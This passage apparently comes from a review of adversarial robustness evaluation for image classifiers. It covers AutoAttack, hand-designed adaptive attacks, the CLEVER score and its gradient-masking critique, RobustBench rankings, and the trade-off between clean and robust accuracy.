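Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The individual results show why different attacks are needed. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD left 89.48% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% with the logit ratio loss. On a network with k-winners-take-all units, FAB left accuracy unchanged at 79.28%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44%.

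AutoAttack's fixed design makes it easy to use but also limits it. It cannot be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious inputs. Tramèr and colleagues had studied four of the same defences, and on two of them AutoAttack only partly succeeded where their attacks succeeded completely. They stated the general problem as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it.

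### Attacks designed by hand

Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences from leading conferences so that each illustrated a different idea. For each one, they read the paper and the code, guessed where the defence might be weak, and tried the simplest attack that could exploit that weakness. They made an attack more complicated only when a simpler one failed.

No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, but breaking them required no new technique. The original evaluations often failed because they used a loss function that could reach its maximum without fooling the network, added up several loss terms that interfered with each other, or attacked only part of the system. Many papers also said that their defence was stronger when combined with adversarial training, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

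The inventors of twelve of the defences confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that some version of the ideas might improve robustness, but that nobody had yet shown this. They also concluded that no automated tool could replace an attack designed for the particular defence.

### Automating the search

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used a program to choose how to combine AutoAttack's components. Scionis and colleagues start from a larger pool of attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation. Their program repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack adds the most per query, until it reaches a chosen total. Testers can then accept a less accurate evaluation in exchange for fewer queries, which AutoAttack does not allow, and get results for every perturbation size at once.

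These ensembles were compared with AutoAttack on 13 defences that had not been used to choose the attacks. In the L2 norm, the ensemble did at least as well on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. In the L-infinity norm, it did at least as well on up to 10. The program also measures how close an ensemble comes to the best result of the entire pool. The gap to the true worst case may be larger, because every attack in the pool may miss the same perturbation.

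*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a system that has more than 50 attacks and screens a network for gradient masking before running any of them. On CIFAR-10 networks from a public leaderboard, 92% of its warnings were correct. This figure does not show how many masked networks the screening missed, which matters more to someone relying on the absence of a warning.

All these systems choose from existing attacks, so the informal theorem still applies to them. An AI agent that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack would be closer to what Tramèr and colleagues did by hand. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best agent broke 75% of defences written as tidy exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. Another model broke 54% and 21%. Agents have improved since, so these percentages are probably out of date, but they show that some adaptive attacks can be automated.

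### A claim from 2026

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, reported high robustness on CIFAR-10 from a network trained without adversarial inputs. Its units act as oscillators that synchronize with their neighbours. Before learning the classes, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. Because the oscillators start from random states, Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomized defences, which consists of two APGD attacks. They averaged each gradient over 20 draws. The table gives their results at a budget of 8/255.

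| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| AutoAttack, randomized version | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| PGD inputs made against a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Habibi and colleagues ran several checks for masking. They varied the number of PGD steps, ran Square Attack, tested transferred inputs, and measured accuracy under random noise. It is reassuring that more steps lowered accuracy and that Square Attack was less effective than the gradient attacks. But the transferred inputs were more effective than any white-box attack, which is one of the five warning signs. A white-box attacker could use the same inputs, so the robust accuracy cannot be much above 70.59%, and it is probably lower. They acknowledged that AutoAttack had not found the worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks might reduce the accuracy further. They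 did not report an attack with an unlimited budget or a test with planted inputs.

Randomness is probably not the main reason the attacks fail, because a version with fixed starting states scored 76.81%. Giving each oscillator four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues took this to mean that robustness requires tightly coupled oscillators, but the same collapse would occur if the two-dimensional version merely hid its gradients and the four-dimensional one did not.

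The comparison with earlier work is also uncertain. The previous best result they cite, 71.29%, comes from a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Talluri reports that Kassis and others showed in 2025 that the robustness of such defences collapses once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples enough of the randomness.

### Errors in attacks

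Defenders can fairly reply that attacks are programs too and may contain mistakes. In the clearest example, Fort found that the first attack on the multi-resolution defence had exceeded its perturbation budget, which made the defence look weaker than it was.

Mistakes in the other direction are harder to notice. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of one defence because PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and more than 32% with another loss, although the two rates usually differ by a few points. The defence's PGD code left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. When the network was confident, the gradient was tiny, so the perturbations barely moved. The defence used the same faulty code to estimate an image's distance from a class boundary, so the mistake may have weakened the defence as well as its evaluation.

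A successful attack is much easier to check than a failed one. It produces an image, so anyone can measure the change and run the image through the original network. Checking a failed attack requires examining the attack method, because there is no such image to test.

### What a certificate adds

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a certificate gives a lower bound, and together they can confine the true value to a narrow range. One of the MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested had a reported accuracy of 96.38% under attack at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%, and a certificate guaranteed at least 93.32%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 93.32% and 93.96%, which leaves 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided.

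For those 64 images, neither method gives an answer. A missing certificate does not show that an adversarial input exists, because the proof method may be too crude. Certifiers can also contain errors, and Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established neural network verifiers.

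## How the defences compare on one scale, and what robustness costs

Researchers have tested their defences on different datasets, with different attacks and budgets, so the published figures seldom show which defence adds more robustness. The results also conflict on whether robustness lowers clean accuracy. A fair comparison needs a common scale, and there have been two main attempts at one. The first is a score computed from the network's gradients without running an attack, and the second is a public ranking that tests every network with the same attack.

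### The CLEVER score

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed CLEVER, which estimates a distance that no successful perturbation can be shorter than. It builds on the guarantee of Hein and Andriushchenko, which divides the gap between two classes' scores by G, the largest gradient of that gap near the image. Computing G exactly is infeasible for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it:

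1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image and compute the gradient of the gap at each.
2. Record the largest gradient norm, and repeat the draw 500 times.
3. Fit a probability distribution to the 500 recorded values and take its upper end as the estimate of G.
4. Divide the gap by this estimate.

The third step uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The largest of many random draws tends to follow one of three families of distributions, and one of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. Suppose the gap is 2 and the recorded values lie between 4.2 and 4.8. A reverse Weibull distribution fitted to those values might end at 5, slightly above the largest of them, which gives a score of 2/5 = 0.4.

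Weng and colleagues computed the score for a convolutional network in its ordinary form, with defensive distillation, and with bounded ReLU units. They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which fooled every network on every image. The table gives the average L2 distances.

| Network | MNIST: attack | MNIST: CLEVER | CIFAR-10: attack | CIFAR-10: CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.195 | 0.072 |
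| Defensive distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| Bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.159 | 0.045 |

They concluded that both defences made the networks more resilient, except for bounded ReLU on CIFAR-10. The attack distances only partly support this. Distillation on CIFAR-10 raised both the score and the attack distance, but bounded ReLU on MNIST raised the score by 16% while the attack succeeded with perturbations 11% smaller.

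The results for targeted attacks give more reason to doubt the score. When the target was the least likely class, the MNIST network with bounded ReLU had an average score of 3.312, but the attack succeeded with an average distance of only 2.349. A true lower limit cannot exceed the size of a perturbation that works, so the score was too high for at least some images. On ImageNet, the score exceeded the attack's L2 distance for 15% to 25% of images with one network and for at most 4% with two others.

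### The dispute over masked gradients

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER estimates a bound without guaranteeing it. Suppose an undefended network first rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. Its answers hardly change, but the rounding function is flat between its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero and the network's CLEVER score wrongly indicates extreme robustness.

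The theory behind CLEVER does not allow for jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very short, steep ramp. The ramp satisfies the theory, but random samples will almost never hit it. He added that ordinary computer arithmetic can have the same effect by rounding small gradients to zero, as in saturated sigmoid networks, without any warning to the tester.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for designers, who can see the whole network. A designer can use the logits to avoid a saturated softmax, and can ignore a rounding step when computing gradients, as in BPDA. They tested this on an ImageNet network with two transformations that hide gradients. The transformations no longer inflated the score. With the second most likely class as the target, it averaged 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115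 with JPEG compression.

This answers the objection when the masking is a separate step that the designer knows about, a case Goodfellow had already conceded. It does not help with saturated units inside the network, because there is no separate step to ignore. Weng and colleagues also argued that sampling many random points should reach beyond a small masked region around the image, which is plausible for some masking that networks learn in training. But CLEVER still depends on the tester's knowledge of the network, as an attack does, and it produces no adversarial image that others could check.

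They also derived a version for networks with smooth units, which uses the slope b at the image and the largest curvature a nearby. The safe distance is

(−b + √(b² + 2a · gap)) / a.

With a gap of 2, a slope of 3 and a curvature of 4, the distance is (−3 + 5) / 4 = 0.5. On a CIFAR-10 network with the least likely class as the target, this version gave an average score of 0.051 and the original gave 0.057, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 0.310. Either the scores are far too cautious or much better attacks exist, but we can't tell which from these figures.

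### RobustBench and its leading networks

RobustBench is a public ranking of networks tested with AutoAttack. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest robust accuracy found for each network. Its main categories are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, and ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

To qualify, a network must have gradients that are not zero almost everywhere, produce the same output each time it receives the same input, and classify without running an optimization loop. These rules exclude defences that AutoAttack cannot test reliably, but they also exclude many of the early ideas. Random crops and the noise in R-Blur make the output vary for the same input, and the vanishing gradients of a defensively distilled network conflict with the gradient rule.

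The top CIFAR-10 entry in April 2026 was a convolutional network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), trained with 300 million synthetic images. The top CIFAR-100 entry, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), used 50 million. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* reported higher AutoAttack results with a vision transformer, which was not among the ranking's top three on CIFAR-10. The table includes that transformer and *MeanSparse*, the method that removes small variations after training.

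| Dataset | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | *MeanSparse* | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% | No adaptive test known |
| CIFAR-100 | *Better Diffusion Models* | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | *MeanSparse* | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
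| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | 82.45% | 44.07% | No adaptive test known |
| ImageNet | *MeanSparse* | 78.80% | 62.12% | No adaptive test known |

On both CIFAR datasets, an adaptive attack erased the gain from *MeanSparse*. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 73.10%, which is lower than that of the network it was added to, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell below the original network's. On ImageNet, *MeanSparse* raised AutoAttack accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12%, but until someone runs the adaptive attack there too, 59.56% is the safer estimate of the network's robust accuracy.

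All of these networks rely on adversarial training. The vision transformer uses the TRADES comparison term, and its standard design has GELU units, one of the smooth activation functions that Xie and colleagues tested. It also uses label smoothing, a simple form of soft labels that shares part of each label's probability among the classes. Smoothing helped only slightly, raising AutoAttack accuracy in a smaller version of the transformer from 70.52% to between 70.88% and 71.07%.

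Researchers continue to study activation functions as an addition to adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99 percentage points for a small CIFAR-10 network under a combination of attacks, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Given what happened to *MeanSparse*, this gain needs to be tested with an attack designed for the new component.

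Ranking finished networks cannot separate the effect of the training method from the effects of network size and training data. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same small residual network on CIFAR-10 with different methods. Their versions of logit pairing compare probabilities on clean and adversarial images.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds per pass through the data |
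|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Uniform random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 3 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 25 |
| Pairing, classification loss on adversarial images | 73.98% | 48.41% | 36 |
| Pairing, classification loss on clean images | 81.47% | 49.05% | 36 |

Training on a many-step attack provides nearly all the robustness. A comparison term adds two to three points, and its exact form affects clean accuracy more than robust accuracy.

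### Why robustness might lower clean accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable. In a simplified example, one feature of an input, equal to +1 or −1, matches the class 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features each lean towards the correct class by only 0.03, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Their average still leans by 0.03, but its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

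An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can shift that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack barely affects the strong feature. A robust classifier must therefore rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95% however much training data it has.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues called such useful but fragile patterns non-robust features and tested whether real images contain them. They perturbed training images until a network classified them as a chosen wrong class, relabelled the images with that class, and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help identify the classes in real photographs.

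### How large the loss is

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured the loss in accuracy for 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench. He compared each with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture, and with the most accurate ordinary network on the dataset. The table gives averages, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Networks | Clean | AutoAttack | Gap to similar architecture | Gap to best ordinary network |
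|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.5 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.6 | −12.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.5 | −17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.5 | −29.5 |

The gap to the best ordinary network overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because it also reflects better architectures and more data. The best ImageNet model, for example, trained on billions of images from outside the dataset. Comparing networks by architecture is fairer, but it may understate the loss. Many of the leading robust networks trained on synthetic images that their ordinary counterparts did not have, and these images might have made the ordinary networks more accurate too. About half of the architecture matches are only approximate. With exact matches alone, the average gaps range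 from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

The loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. But the ten most robust ImageNet networks were still an average of 13.1 points behind the best ordinary one, compared with 5.9 points on CIFAR-10.

Early papers, however, reported slight gains in clean accuracy, both when Shaham and colleagues trained on one-step perturbations and with virtual adversarial training. The most likely explanation is that these networks were overfitting, and perturbed training images reduce overfitting even when the perturbations are not adversarial. In the MNIST tests of virtual adversarial training, random perturbations alone produced more than half of the gain.

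The early attacks were also weak, so a network could resist them without giving up its non-robust features. Mądry and colleagues later found that PGD training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than FGSM training did, which fits this explanation.

### Data, computing and the human limit

More data can raise both clean and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer on mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images generated by a diffusion model. With only real images, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% generated images, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%.

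Differences in overfitting probably explain much of this improvement. In experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the PGD-trained network was 25 points more accurate under attack on its training images than on test images. The difference was 16 points for TRADES and 8 points for pairing with the classification loss on adversarial images.

With enough data, the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can also change. Raising the TRADES weight β from 2 to 6 lowered the transformer's clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 71.22% to 70.69%. The heavier penalty therefore improved neither, whereas in the original TRADES experiments it had increased robustness while lowering clean accuracy.

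Further gains require a lot of computing. Wu and colleagues increased AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97% with a larger transformer and five times as many passes through the data. Each training step took over three times as long, so the extra 3.66 points required about 16 times as much computing.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to show how robust accuracy depends on network size and on the amount and quality of data. The curves levelled off at about 90% on CIFAR-10, so scaling alone would not reach perfect robustness. They also showed people the perturbed images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from this small study that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of the images no longer looked like their original class, as Fort had found with his lecture audience. If this estimate is right, the highest meaningful score is about 90%, some 16 points above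 the current best of about 74%.

### Other norms, budgets and random noise

A network's rank depends heavily on which perturbations the tester allows. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images under several norms, with an L1 budget of 12. The table shows five of these networks, using the lower of the results from AutoAttack and their own attack ensemble.

| Norm used in training | L1, 12 | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
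|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.5% |
| L2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 40.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| L0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The first network would look excellent in an L-infinity ranking but nearly defenceless in an L1 ranking. Training on three norms at once did not give the best all-round result, although the networks also differ in size and training data. On ImageNet, the rankings are more similar across norms, and three networks from one research group were near the top under every norm.

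The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, the network in the first row came first when Scionis and colleagues took all budgets into account, but at 8/255 its L-infinity accuracy was 66.5%, while two other networks reached 67.8%. Under the L2 norm, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places as the budget varied. On ImageNet at 4/255, a network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with a gradient penalty had an accuracy of 53.9%, compared with 45.2% for an adversarially trained network, but the adversarially trained network did better at larger budgets.

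Results are worse when the attacker can choose among many kinds of perturbation. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark of 16 networks, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was lower than random guessing would achieve.

For accidental faults such as sensor noise, average-case robustness may matter more than worst-case robustness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often correctly classified images stay correctly classified when uniform random noise changes each pixel by up to a given amount. They found that adversarial training beat training on noise even by this measure. The measure leaves out images that the network gets wrong without noise, so multiplying it by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all images that the network gets right under noise.

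| Training | Correct images that stay correct, noise 0.03 | Share of all images, noise 0.03 | Correct images that stay correct, noise 0.12 | Share of all images, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 92.6% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 99.1% | 93.3% | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| PGD | 99.6% | 83.5% | 94.9% | 79.5% |

The PGD-trained network performs worst of the three under faint noise, because its lower clean accuracy outweighs its robustness to noise, but it clearly performs best under strong noise.

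### The defences side by side

The last table compares the original claims for the main defences with the results of the strongest known tests. Percentages are accuracies under attack unless otherwise noted. Most rows cannot be compared directly because their datasets and budgets differ. The later figures for PGD training and TRADES are from Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests of the published networks.

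| Defence | Dataset and budget | Original figure | Strongest known test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Contractive Network | MNIST, no fixed budget | 8% to 27% more distortion needed | No strong test |
| Input-gradient penalty, early form | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | Tested on other datasets | 0.0% |
| Input-gradient penalty, smooth units | ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 51.58% | 51.58% (AutoAttack) |
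| Parseval network | CIFAR-100, L2 1% of image length | 55.41% (FGSM) | No strong test |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 73.2% certified | Certificate is a lower limit |
| One-step adversarial training | ImageNet, L-infinity 16/255 | 73.9% (one-step attack) | 1.5% |
| Robust optimization, one step | CIFAR-10, stored inputs | 65.01% | No strong test |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 45.8% | 44.04% |
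| Stability training | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | Tested on accidental changes only | 0.15% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | ImageNet, L-infinity 16/255 | 27.9% | 0.1%, possibly a different network |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Defensive distillation | MNIST, up to 112 pixels | 99.55% of attempts failed | Every attempt succeeded, with 19 pixels changed on average |
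| Crop around the object | ImageNet, about 5.3/255 per pixel | 54.01% | No strong test |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L-infinity 8/255 | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| R-Blur | ImageNet, L-infinity up to about 2/255 | 17.2% | No test with moving fixation points |
| Multi-resolution ensemble | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | About 72% | About 11%, on a weaker version |
| RBF units | MNIST, L-infinity 0.25 | 44.6% (FGSM) | No strong test |
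| Saturated sigmoid network | MNIST, L-infinity 0.25 | 94.43% | 1.7%, on a rebuilt network |
| Bounded ReLU with noise | CIFAR-10, no fixed budget | 55.65% (replayed inputs) | 0% |
| Dense associative memory | MNIST, no fixed budget | 97% (replayed inputs) | No strong test |
| k-winners-take-all with PGD training | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 50.7% | At most 20.44%, on a similar network |
| SiLU units with adversarial training | ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 42.3% (PGD) | No AutoAttack result |
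| *MeanSparse* | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 73.10% |
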